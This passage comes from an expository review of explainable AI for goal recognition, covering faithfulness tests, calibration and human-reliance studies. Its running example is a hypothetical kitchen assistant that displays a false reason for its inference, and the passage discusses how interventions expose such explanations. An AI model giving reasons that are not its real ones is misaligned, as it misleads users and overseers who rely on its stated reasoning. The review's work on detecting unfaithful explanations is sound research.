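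| Task and measure | Best black box | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students, precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses, precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

For the houses, readability lowered accuracy by one point on one measure and seven on the other. An assistant that can interrupt its user only a few times is in a similar position to the tax assessors. Its designer should measure accuracy on the cases where it would act, because a small difference in overall accuracy can hide a larger one in those cases.

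Bell and colleagues then ran a study for each task, with 168 people who worked in education or property. Each person used one black box and one readable model. They had to predict each model's output for a student or house and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. Black boxes and readable models did not differ significantly on either task, and people found the readable models more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the most important feature was the question at the top or one of the end points, although they had been instructed otherwise.

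These results do not show that people understand black boxes. All participants saw a ranking of the features by importance, even those who used a black box with no further explanation, so the study tested whether a tree diagram or a formula helps people who already have a ranking. The black box was also a random forest, which combines many trees. Nobody tested whether people could understand the different model that had the seven-point lead on houses. Finally, an audit requires judging whether a model's predictions rest on good reasons, which is harder than predicting what the model will do.

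### Accuracy after a person has checked

Readability could be worth a loss of accuracy if it helps people to catch mistakes. Let a be the model's accuracy, d the share of its errors that the user corrects, and f the share of its correct inferences that the user wrongly overturns. Then:

accuracy after checking = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

A low d means overreliance, where the user accepts wrong inferences. A high f means underreliance, where the user rejects right ones.

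Suppose a black box is right 90% of the time, and its users correct 10% of its errors and never overturn a correct inference. Accuracy after checking is then 91%. Suppose a readable model is right 85% of the time, and its users overturn 2% of its correct inferences. To reach 91% as well, they would have to correct about 51% of its errors. The explanations would have to raise the correction rate about fivefold to offset the model's lower accuracy and the overturned inferences.

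By the same formula, checking helps only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a). If a model is right 90% of the time, users have to correct its errors at more than nine times the rate at which they overturn its correct inferences. If it is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 99. As models improve, users who overturn even a few correct inferences can easily make the results worse.

Whether explanations can raise d that much depends on who checks the model's inference. A cook knows which dish they are making and can correct a wrong guess without an explanation, so giving up five points of accuracy for a readable model would gain nothing. Explanations are more useful to someone who doesn't know the true goal, such as a safety driver judging where another car will turn.

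### Errors that people can learn to expect

Users can also catch more errors if they know when to expect them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin gave its opinion on each object. Workers who accepted Marvin's opinion earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also press a button to get the correct answer, but then earned nothing. At these rates, accepting pays only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

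The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so to do well they had to learn when Marvin made mistakes. They earned more when its errors followed one simple pattern, such as small circles, than when there were two patterns, and more when the objects had fewer features to track. If errors occurred only among objects that fitted the pattern, more workers made the right choice as the game went on. In a version where Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed near half.

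Bansal and colleagues conclude that two systems with the same accuracy can lead to different team results. Suppose two kitchen assistants are each right 90% of the time, but one makes mistakes only when guests are coming and the other makes them at random. The cook can learn to tell the first assistant the dish in advance whenever guests are coming, but has no similar way to avoid the second assistant's mistakes. A designer might therefore reasonably choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors are more predictable.

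A readable model does not necessarily make regular errors. The model that uses only hand direction is very simple, but its mistakes look random to anyone watching the hand. Bansal and colleagues tested 25 workers per condition in an abstract game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. They did not show the workers any explanations. Their experiment shows that regular errors help people, but not that readable models or explanations make errors easier to predict.

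### Readable teammates in Overcooked

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared readable and opaque partners in Overcooked. The readable partner chose its actions with a small decision tree, which had two end points in one kitchen and three in the other. The opaque partner was a neural network. The trees describe the partner's actions rather than its inferences about what the person wants, but the comparison shows how much a readable structure can reduce performance in a shared task.

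With simulated teammates, the tree averaged 315 points and the network 403 in a kitchen where players had to pass items across a barrier. In a larger kitchen where cooperation was optional, the tree averaged 171 and the network 295. The tree's readability is probably not the only cause of these gaps, because the network trained with a varied population of partners, while the tree trained with just one.

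Fifty people then played four rounds in each kitchen, in five groups of ten:

- One group could edit the tree between rounds.
- One group saw a new tree after the AI had retrained itself on their play.
- One group saw a tree that never changed.
- One group played with that same tree without seeing it.
- One group played with the neural network.

In the kitchen with the barrier, the network's group achieved significantly higher best scores than any other group. In the larger kitchen, people who could edit the tree did better than those who could only look at it, and their scores did not differ significantly from the network group's. Seeing the unchanging tree gave people no measurable advantage over playing with it without seeing it.

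In this experiment, a readable model helped only when people could change it. Paleja and colleagues found that people familiar with decision trees improved more over the rounds in the larger kitchen, and ratings of the editing interface varied widely. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed smaller benefits. No group came close to the 408 points that a simple hand-written cooperative strategy earned in the larger kitchen, so both kinds of partner had plenty of room to improve.

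### Detail and workload

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people have time to take it in. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) measured how an explanation's level of detail affects readers. They explained reward functions, which assign a value to each outcome for an AI agent. In one experiment, every square of a five-by-five grid had a value, and the explanation was a coloured map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions.

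They measured each map's complexity and distortion. Complexity is the amount of information the map keeps about which square is which. Two equally large regions give one bit, and four give two. Distortion is the average squared error from using a region's average value in place of each square's true value. Suppose four squares are worth 0, 0, 1 and 1. Putting equal squares in the same region gives a distortion of zero. Putting a 0 and a 1 in each region gives a distortion of 0.25, although both maps have two regions and a complexity of one bit.

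After studying a map, participants ranked the squares by value, planned a route, and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. Maps with more distortion led to worse rankings in every version of the experiment, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.97. Participants reported a higher workload for more complex maps. In the combined data from the grid, the fitted workload score rose from about 80 for a map with no information to about 147 for one with two bits of information.

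The evidence on workload is weaker than the evidence on distortion. When Sanneman and colleagues analysed the four versions separately, the correlation was significant in only one, though it was significant in both experiments once they combined the data and allowed for differences between people. In the second experiment, which assigned values to colours, distortion had no reliable effect on how well people planned their routes. One likely reason is that people had to translate between the map and the separate grid where they planned.

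Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that simplified explanations may be less faithful and that other researchers would rather avoid them. They still consider such explanations useful because many black boxes currently come with none. Their method lets a designer set a limit on complexity and then look for the explanation with the least distortion within that limit.

They did not test explanations of inferred human goals, but the same reasoning could apply to them. Suppose a kitchen display has room for four groups of dishes. The cook would learn more about the robot's next actions if the dishes were grouped by the ingredients it would fetch next than if they were grouped alphabetically, and the display would take no longer to read.

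## Testing whether an explanation gives the model's real reasons

Designers can check inferred goals against people's true goals, and stated reasons against the model itself, without recruiting any users.

### Scoring the inference

A robot that fetches ingredients for a cook needs its recogniser to identify the stew while the cook still needs those ingredients. Researchers therefore measure accuracy after the recogniser has seen different shares of the behaviour. Accuracy at 50%, for example, is the share of test problems in which the recogniser identifies the true goal after seeing the first half of the actions.

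A goal recogniser's measured accuracy depends on how the test treats ties. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) argues that an assistant with several equally probable goals would have to pick one at random. *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024), which compares five methods on 15 standard domains, counts an answer as correct if the true goal is among the recognised ones. In the earlier grid example, all three destinations are still tied after four of the eight moves. At that point, the recogniser's accuracy is 100% under the second rule, but a random pick would be right only a third of the time.

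*Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) deals with this by also reporting the spread, the average number of goals tied for first place. In a block-stacking test with about 20 possible goals, *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) reports one recogniser with an accuracy of 94.5% and a spread of 8.66, and another with an accuracy of 65.2% and a spread of 1.71. The first has higher accuracy but often leaves an assistant with many goals to choose from.

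Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the recogniser was. A recogniser is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that goals it rates at 70% are the true ones 70% of the time. Entropy, which the cooking robot used to decide when to ask a question, measures how spread out the probabilities are, not whether they are calibrated. A recogniser that is always certain has an entropy of zero, even if it is always wrong.

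The Brier score does penalise unjustified confidence:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to goal i, and yᵢ is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 2, which means complete certainty about a wrong goal. Alshehri and colleagues used this score to grade people's judgments, but it works equally well for a recogniser.

Suppose that when this household's cook takes out onions, the meal is stew 60% of the time, salad 30% and pasta 10%. Two recognisers both rank stew first. The first one predicts these same percentages, so if the meal is stew, it scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26.

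| | Calibrated recogniser | Overconfident recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of stew, salad and pasta | 60%, 30%, 10% | 98%, 1%, 1% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Brier score if the meal is stew | 0.26 | 0.0006 |
| Brier score if the meal is salad | 0.86 | 1.94 |
| Brier score if the meal is pasta | 1.26 | 1.94 |
| Average Brier score | 0.54 | 0.78 |

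Accuracy cannot distinguish the two, and entropy makes the worse one look better. Only the Brier score reveals the overconfidence.

A faithful explanation does not fix this problem. In the earlier noisy-planning example, fetching the pan first raised the probability of stew to 88% because the designer had set β at 1. If real cooks are erratic enough that β should be 0.1, only 55% of those who fetch the pan first are making stew. "Stew, 88%, because you fetched the pan first" would still be faithful, since the pan is the model's reason, but the model would be giving the pan a weight of evidence of 2.0 instead of 0.2. Showing a sensible reason next to the 88% may even make the user less likely to question the number.

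### A false explanation to test

Nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests make different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

Suppose the kitchen assistant computes the log-odds of salad against stew as −1 + 3 × (lunchtime) + 0.1 × (kale out). At lunchtime, with the kale out, it gives salad a probability of 89% and displays "salad, because you took out the kale", although its prediction depends mainly on the time of day.

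### Predicting the output from the explanation

If an explanation gives the model's real reasons, people who read it should be better at predicting what the model will do in new cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests this in two phases. A predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. It then predicts again with the explanation, and any improvement is due to the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that an explanation can also make predictions worse by misleading the predictor, or make little difference because the predictor was already accurate.

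A false explanation can pass this test if the false reason usually occurs with the real one. Suppose half of the household's meals are lunches, and kale appears at 90% of lunches and 10% of dinners. Anyone who believes the assistant's explanation will predict "salad" whenever the kale is out, and will be right about the assistant's output 90% of the time. The error shows up only at meals where only one of the two is present, such as a dinner with kale.

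This complicates the finding in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that language models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict the behaviour of every model evaluated. The test cases came from real data, so they are more natural than artificial edits, but they can preserve correlations like the one between kale and lunch.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) applied the test to AI agents they had trained themselves, so they knew the agents' preferences. In the survival game Crafter, they rewarded one agent for pursuing diamonds and another for collecting items, and penalised a third for attacking monsters. A language model then explained the agents' behaviour. A language model evaluator turned each explanation into five predictions about what the agent would do in an altered situation, and the researchers ran the agent to check them.

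The explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions came true. When the system tested doubtful claims on the agent before including them, the figure rose to 46%. When the language model reflected on its draft instead, the figure rose only to 18%. Each explanation determines its own test questions, so a cautious explanation may get easier ones. The scores are therefore better for comparing methods than for judging how much of an explanation is true. They also concern AI agents' preferences, which are easier to verify than a person's goals.

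In their Minecraft study, Oguntola and colleagues used two simple classifiers, a decision tree and a support vector machine, as the predictors. Each was given the activations on the named concept axes and had to identify what kind of destination the network had predicted. The tree was right in 93.0% of cases and the support vector machine in 92.0%, so the activations contain information about the prediction.

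However, there were only three kinds of destination: a critical victim, a non-critical victim, and a door or other opening, so a classifier could do well without identifying which of the 34 victims the network had picked. The 93.0% is also hard to judge without the accuracy of a classifier that always names the most common kind.

An activation also does not prove that a concept influenced the network's prediction. Three of the ten concepts record what is in view, and players often head for something they can see. The classifiers could therefore have predicted the kind of destination from what was in view, even if the network did not use those axes in its own prediction. Testing this would require changing an activation and checking whether the predicted destination changes, which Oguntola and colleagues left to future work.

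### Changing the cited reason

An intervention shows that the kitchen assistant's explanation is false. If the tester puts the kale back without changing the time, the probability of salad falls from 89% to 88%. If the tester leaves the kale out and changes the time to evening, the probability falls to 29%.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests whether a language model's explanation gives its real reasons by comparing the concepts that most affect an answer with the concepts the explanation mentions. *RFEval* (2026) instead inserts written reasoning that supports a different answer and checks whether the rest of the model's output follows from it.

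Interventions can also make a true reason look false. Suppose another assistant infers salad from either the kale or the salad bowl, and both are out. Removing only one doesn't change the inference, because the other is enough. The tester has to remove both to discover that the assistant uses them. A false reason can look true when a change affects more than the tester intended, for example if picking up the kale reveals a salad bowl behind it.

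The effect of intervening on a model's activations also depends on where the tester writes the change. Holmov and colleagues tried to change three models' representations of a user, in 86 ways per model. For each change, they compared a learned matrix for writing it into the activations with a random one. The learned matrix worked better for 85 of the 86 changes in Llama-3.1-8B, 71 in OLMo-3-7B and 62 in Qwen3-8B. A tester who used only the random matrix might have concluded that the models made little use of the information.

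### Removing the cited evidence

Some explanations highlight the words or actions that supposedly mattered most. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes tests of these explanations that delete the highlighted evidence and measure how much the model's confidence falls. A larger fall counts as greater faithfulness.

The weakness of these tests is that the model's confidence could fall whichever actions the tester deletes, because a cooking record with several actions missing may resemble nothing in the model's training data. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) controls for this by comparing the highlighted words with 50 random sets of the same size. It keeps the highlighted words and removes the rest, the reverse of the earlier tests. In its example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone score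 0.72. This is better than 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%.

Basu and Chakraborty tested highlighted words by deleting all the others. The highlighted words did worse than randomly chosen ones in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and highlighting method. The result also depended on how they removed the other words. For one Llama model, on a task about how two sentences relate logically, the win rate was 86.4% when they deleted the other words and 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other examples. They recommend using both methods and treating any disagreement between them as uncertainty about the result.

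These experiments mostly used small language models that classify text, but the same baseline would suit a goal recogniser. Removing the action that XGR cites should change the posterior more than removing a random action.

### Randomising the model

Another test is whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, or retrains the model on shuffled labels, and generates the explanations again. If the new explanations look much the same as the originals, the originals cannot reflect what the model learned. Many saliency methods have this fault, which is one reason Oguntola and colleagues chose named concepts instead.

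Their own concept activations would fail one version of the test, because randomising only the layers after the concepts would scramble the predicted destinations but leave every activation unchanged.

An explanation method can pass the randomisation test without giving the model's real reasons. Suppose the kitchen assistant always cites the ingredient that best matches its own past predictions. Randomising the model would change which ingredient it cites, so the method would pass. But the trained assistant would still cite the kale, whether or not the kale was its real reason.

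### Planting a known reason

Testers can also create a case in which they know the real reason. They could train a kitchen assistant to infer from the time alone that someone intends to make salad, then check which explanation methods identify the time as the reason. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) instead inserts influences into the prompt, such as a neutral phrase at a random point, and compares the model's decision and explanation with and without the insertion. If the phrase changed the decision, a faithful explanation should mention it.

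Planted reasons may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this with unexpected behaviour they found by running models on prompts from sources such as real user conversations. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only one of 30 answers.

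They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and asked it whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent could use one of three tools that read the model's activations, all of which had helped uncover planted behaviour in earlier studies. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than they were with the conversation alone.

The tools usually revealed both the cue and the behaviour, but almost never that the cue caused the behaviour. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A user model read from activations has the same limit. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the agent only to read activations, so the experiment did not cover tools that change them.

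### Checking inferences against predictions

Inferring goals from actions is the reverse of predicting actions from goals, so another test is whether a model does the two consistently. If a language model predicts that people making stew will fetch the pan first, it should assign stew a higher probability after observing that action. This test requires neither human judgments nor access to the model's activations.

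In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o about a character who could open a nearby box or a basket 50 steps away, each containing apples, oranges or both. They asked it to predict the character's choice for every combination of contents, beliefs and tastes. They then applied Bayes' rule to these predictions to calculate what GPT-4o should infer about the character from each choice.

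GPT-4o's actual inferences fell well short of the near-perfect match that a consistent model would produce. An easier test required only that the inferred beliefs and tastes lead the model to predict the observed choice, and GPT-4o did not pass this reliably either. The researchers also compared its inferences with those it made in a logically identical story about choosing between two films. The correlation between the two stories was 0.78 for inferred beliefs but only 0.18 for inferred tastes.

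If such a model explains that someone walked to the basket because she likes oranges, it may not predict the same choice for the next person who likes oranges. The test is limited because a model can be consistent and still be wrong. The result comes from one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and may not hold for current models.

### Agreement with human annotators

Alshehri and colleagues also compared XGR's explanations with the ones people would choose. Three graduate students watched the first part of 15 Sokoban games and learned which goals the recogniser favoured and which it rejected. They picked the one or two moves that best answered "why this goal?" and "why not that one?", and suggested what the player would have done if the goal had been different. The researchers judged XGR against the students' majority choice.

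XGR agreed fully with this standard in 11 of the 15 games for "why", in 14 for "why not", and in 11 for the alternative action. In one disagreement, the annotators gave the player's second move as the answer to both questions, while XGR gave it only for "why not". Alshehri and colleagues later showed the annotators both explanations for the games where they had disagreed with XGR, and all three annotators preferred XGR's, so their first choices were not a very firm standard. The follow-up could only favour XGR, though, because it left out the games where they had agreed.

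This comparison measures plausibility. The annotators saw the moves and the goals, but not how the recogniser computed its posteriors, so they could report only which moves seemed most revealing to them. Since XGR uses only the posteriors, its agreement with the annotators would have been the same if the recogniser had produced the same posteriors by memorising the maps.

Basu and Chakraborty found no sign that plausible explanations are more faithful. For three language models, they compared the highlighted words with the words human annotators had marked as reasons. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was between −0.04 and 0.04, but with about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak relationship.

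The kitchen assistant's explanation, "Salad, because you took out the kale", would also do well with annotators. If three people watched the cook take out kale at half past twelve and learned that the assistant had inferred salad, they would probably all choose the kale as the reason. But putting the kale back lowers the probability of salad by only one percentage point, and if the cook took out the same kale at seven in the evening, the assistant would infer stew.

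## Testing explanations with people

An explanation that gives the model's real reason may still not help anyone. Suppose the kitchen assistant displayed "salad, because it is half past twelve". One cook might see that this is a poor reason, while another might read only the word "salad" and carry on. Researchers have to test the explanation with people to find out which reaction is more common.

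### What researchers measure

| Measure | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Predicting the system | Says what the system will infer in a new case |
| Judging the goal | Says what the observed person is trying to do |
| Task performance | Does a task with the system, which researchers score by points or errors |
| Time | Makes decisions while the researchers time them |
| Reliance | Accepts or rejects the system's inferences, some of which are wrong |
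| Trust | Rates the system, for example on how reliable it seems |
| Satisfaction | Rates the explanation, for example on how complete it seems |

Predicting what the system will infer is easy to confuse with judging the person's actual goal. If the cook is making stew and the assistant infers salad, a participant who understands the assistant should predict "salad", and one who understands the cook should answer "stew". A participant who has noticed that the assistant always infers salad at lunchtime can predict its lunchtime inferences perfectly without knowing what the cook is making.

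Trust and satisfaction are the easiest to measure, since a few rating scales at the end of a session are enough, and much of what participants reported about TalkTuner and IntentLint concerns trust or satisfaction. But there is no correct rating to compare the answers with, and ratings do not show whether people made better decisions. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves more trust than people gave it before. If an explanation makes people trust right and wrong inferences equally, their trust ratings go up while they catch fewer errors. Satisfaction depends on how plausible an explanation seems, so a false one can score well. Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may switch off a tool they dislike.

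### Counting reliance

Alshehri and colleagues measure reliance with two formulas:

overreliance = wrong decisions when the system was wrong / all cases in which the system was wrong

underreliance = wrong decisions when the system was right / all cases in which the system was right

Suppose a coast-guard officer has to judge where each of 20 ships is heading, and there are three possible ports. A goal recogniser is right about 15 ships and wrong about five. The officer, who sees its answers, is wrong about four of those five ships and three of the other 15. Her overreliance is 4/5, or 80%, and her underreliance is 3/15, or 20%. She is right about 13 ships, two fewer than the recogniser. Overreliance and underreliance don't mean much separately, because accepting every answer would have reduced her underreliance to zero but raised her overreliance to 100%.

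The overreliance formula counts every wrong decision, even one that differs from the system's. Suppose the officer accepted the recogniser's wrong port three times, and once rejected its answer but chose another wrong port. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) counts only the system's errors that people accept, which would put her overreliance at 60%. The two definitions give the same figure when only two answers are possible.

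Neither definition shows that the system caused the mistakes. If officers working alone are usually wrong about three of those five ships, the recogniser accounts for only one extra error. Researchers need a group that works without the system to measure how many errors it adds.

### Explaining a player's goal in Sokoban

Alshehri and colleagues tested XGR, their weight-of-evidence method, in two experiments on people's decisions. In the first, 65 participants watched six ten-second clips of someone playing Sokoban and predicted where the player meant to put the boxes. Everyone saw the recogniser's prediction, and 32 of them also saw XGR's answers to "why this goal?" and "why not that one?". Participants earned a point and a small bonus for each correct answer and lost a point for each wrong one.

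The group with explanations scored higher (p = 0.03). If the explanations had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 3%, below the usual 5% threshold for significance. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that XGR helps people understand the recogniser. But participants had to name the player's goal, not predict the recogniser's output, and they could score by agreeing with the recogniser whenever it was right. The total scores don't show whether the explanations helped participants understand the game or only made them more willing to accept the prediction.

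The results for trust were mixed. Participants who saw explanations rated the recogniser as significantly more reliable (p = 0.03) and safer (p = 0.02). They did not have significantly more confidence in it (p = 0.10) or find it significantly more predictable (p = 0.18). Alshehri and colleagues accept their hypothesis that better understanding increases trust. That is a generous reading, because they compared trust between two groups and did not test whether participants who understood more also trusted more. Average satisfaction with the explanations was between 86 and 89 out of 100, but the study did not compare them with any other explanations.

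### Explaining where a ship is going

The second experiment was larger and had a group that worked without the recogniser. It asked 280 participants to look for illegal fishing, in four groups:

- 70 had no aid;
- 69 saw the recogniser's predictions;
- 72 saw the predictions and the evidence XGR had selected for them;
- 69 saw the predictions, the evidence and counterfactuals, which describe what the ship would have done if it had a different goal.

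Each participant studied eight maps. A typical map showed a ship's path, three ports, areas where fishing was prohibited, and areas where ships had to report their position. Some ships had stopped sending a signal, which could mean the crew were hiding something or the weather was bad. Participants judged how likely the ship was to be heading for each port and whether the Coast Guard should intercept it. The researchers graded both judgments with the Brier score.

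The table gives the results for the ship's destination.

| Comparison | Which group judged better | p |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone or no aid | No aid | 0.002 |
| Full explanations or predictions alone | Full explanations | < 0.001 |
| Full explanations or no aid | Full explanations, but not significantly | 0.1 |

Seeing only the predictions made people worse at the task than having no aid, and adding the full explanation made up for the harm. It remains uncertain whether people with the full explanation did better than they would have done without aid. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that XGR leads to more accurate decisions, but this is well supported only in comparison with predictions alone. If they had left out the group with no aid, as they did in the Sokoban experiment, XGR would have looked like a clear success.

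They suggest that predictions without explanations did harm because people trusted them too much. This is plausible, but the overreliance figures can't confirm it because they cover only the three groups that saw predictions. Participants' comments give some idea of what happened. One who saw only predictions wanted a ship intercepted because its "intention to hide was above 50 percent". Another, who had the full explanation, noticed that the system had inferred with certainty that a ship had entered a prohibited area when the ship was avoiding it.

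Among the groups that saw predictions, XGR's evidence without counterfactuals raised overreliance compared with bare predictions (p = 0.02). Adding counterfactuals lowered it again (p = 0.03), but not significantly below the level for bare predictions. Underreliance, or rejecting correct predictions, was lower with the full explanation than in either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both). The evidence that the full explanation helped people catch more wrong predictions than they did with bare predictions is much weaker. Each person saw only eight maps, so each participant's overreliance depends on only a few cases.

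People who saw evidence without counterfactuals overrelied on the AI more than people who saw only its predictions, but their trust did not differ significantly on any of the four scales. Their satisfaction with the explanation also did not differ significantly from that of the group with counterfactuals. A designer who had collected only ratings would have had no reason to think that the explanation without counterfactuals was misleading people more than the one with them.

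Both kinds of explanation made people significantly slower than those in either group without explanations. In the two groups with explanations, slower decisions about the destination were slightly more accurate (the correlations between time and Brier score were −0.16 and −0.18), so some of the benefit could come from looking at the map for longer. But these two groups took about the same time and differed in how much they relied on the system, so time cannot be the whole reason. This difference is the best evidence in the experiment that the content of an explanation matters.

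None of the aids improved the decision about whether to intercept the ship (p = 0.98), and neither explanation significantly changed how much participants relied on the system for that task. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that participants had too much information to combine. Another possible reason is that knowing where the system thinks a ship is going, and why, is not enough to decide whether the ship's behaviour justifies sending the Coast Guard.

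### How well people infer goals without help

People may accept a wrong prediction because they have little to check it against. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, 200 online workers each saw 25 recorded routes on a six-by-six grid and said which of two destinations the agent was trying to reach. Without a recogniser or explanations, they were right 59.37% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same paper's experiment on readable moves, which used a larger grid, workers were right 55% to 60% of the time when the agents' moves were not chosen to be readable.

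These figures depend on how revealing the routes were, so they do not measure how well people infer goals in general. No observer can do better than chance on a route that suits both destinations equally well. The workers may also have interpreted the routes differently from a model that assumes optimal movement. Such a model agreed with their answers only 49.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% for a model that had learned from recordings how people move in the game. Careless answers by some workers would also have lowered the agreement. If people and a recogniser do judge routes on different grounds, an explanation has to convey the recogniser's grounds before people can assess them.

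The baseline also affects how to interpret overreliance. If an observer would be right 59% of the time alone and the recogniser is right 80% of the time, accepting all of the recogniser's answers is sensible, even though overreliance is then 100%. Such an observer mainly needs help with the 20% of cases the recogniser gets wrong.

Participants in the XGR experiments and in these grid tests all judged someone else's goal, so the results apply more directly to a coast-guard officer than to a user correcting an inference about themselves.

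### Explanations and reliance in other tasks

Larger experiments on explanations and reliance have used tasks other than inferring intent. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that in all of them the AI was more accurate alone than with a person. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together about 75%. Anything that makes people accept more of the AI's answers will improve their results in such a test, whether or not it helps them understand the AI.

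The researchers therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, an American law-school entrance test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

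On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. In all three tasks, no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence alone. The explanations generally made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. People working alone found most of those errors easy to avoid, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less.

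The experiment also tested explanations that one of the researchers had written for the reviews. More workers said these were helpful than said the automatic ones were (53% against 38% for beer, and 50% against 40% for books), but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. This is further evidence against using satisfaction as a substitute for performance. The researcher had picked convincing phrases from each review, so these explanations could not report how the AI had reached its answer. The LSAT arguments likewise came from a preparation book and from the researchers. This limits what we can conclude from the experiment about faithful explanations.

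Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this with 731 people in five experiments, in which a simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

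The highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes too. They suggest that the path saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve without help, whereas following it through a large maze is much easier than searching for the exit. In their other experiments, overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to check and when correct answers earned more money.

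This could help explain why the Coast Guard decision did not improve, since participants had to compare the explanation with several kinds of information on the map. But a path through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because one crossed wall proves the suggestion wrong. "The ship turned north" can be true, and can be the recogniser's real reason, even when the recogniser has inferred the wrong destination. A counterfactual such as "it would have turned south for the second port" is easier to test, because people can check on the map whether a ship bound for that port would turn south. That may be why counterfactuals lowered overreliance in the ship experiment, although Alshehri and colleagues did not test whether this was the reason.

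*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) measured how well people could predict an AI's decisions, rather than how much they relied on it. In the experiment, 340 people predicted how a neural network would classify wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible. Some learned from a small decision tree, some from a list of weights showing how much each attribute counted, and some from a mixture of both. In some trials they could see the explanation, and in others they had to remember it.

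People who could see the tree predicted the network's output correctly 75% of the time for wine and 79% for mushrooms. When they had to remember it, they were right 64% of the time for both. Seeing the list of weights made no significant difference to people who had learned from it. Weights were better than the tree for predicting wines from memory (72% against 64%), and the tree was better for mushrooms when people could see the explanation (79% against 66%). The easier form to use therefore depended on the data and on whether people had to remember the explanation. The explanations agreed with the network in 90% of cases, so even the best group, at 79%, did not use them perfectly.

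In a harder task, people had to change one attribute so that the network's output would change. For wine, people who had learned from weights succeeded in 44% of trials, compared with 27% for those who had learned from the tree. An auditor needs this skill to test whether a cited reason is the real one. Typical users would probably do worse on both tasks, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test.

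These results apply only indirectly to GRIT's trees and to weight of evidence, because none of the three papers involved an intent model. A person's goal is also harder to verify than an exit from a maze, and the evidence for it changes as the person acts.

### A study that could separate inference from explanation

If people judge goals better with a system than without it, the recogniser's inferences may have been good, or its explanations may have helped. People may also have changed their behaviour simply because there was an explanation to read. An experiment could separate these causes by asking people to judge the destinations of ships whose true destinations the researchers had set in advance. It would need four groups:

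- people with no aid;
- people who see the recogniser's predictions and its confidence;
- people who see the same predictions with a placebo explanation;
- people who see the same predictions with the real explanation.

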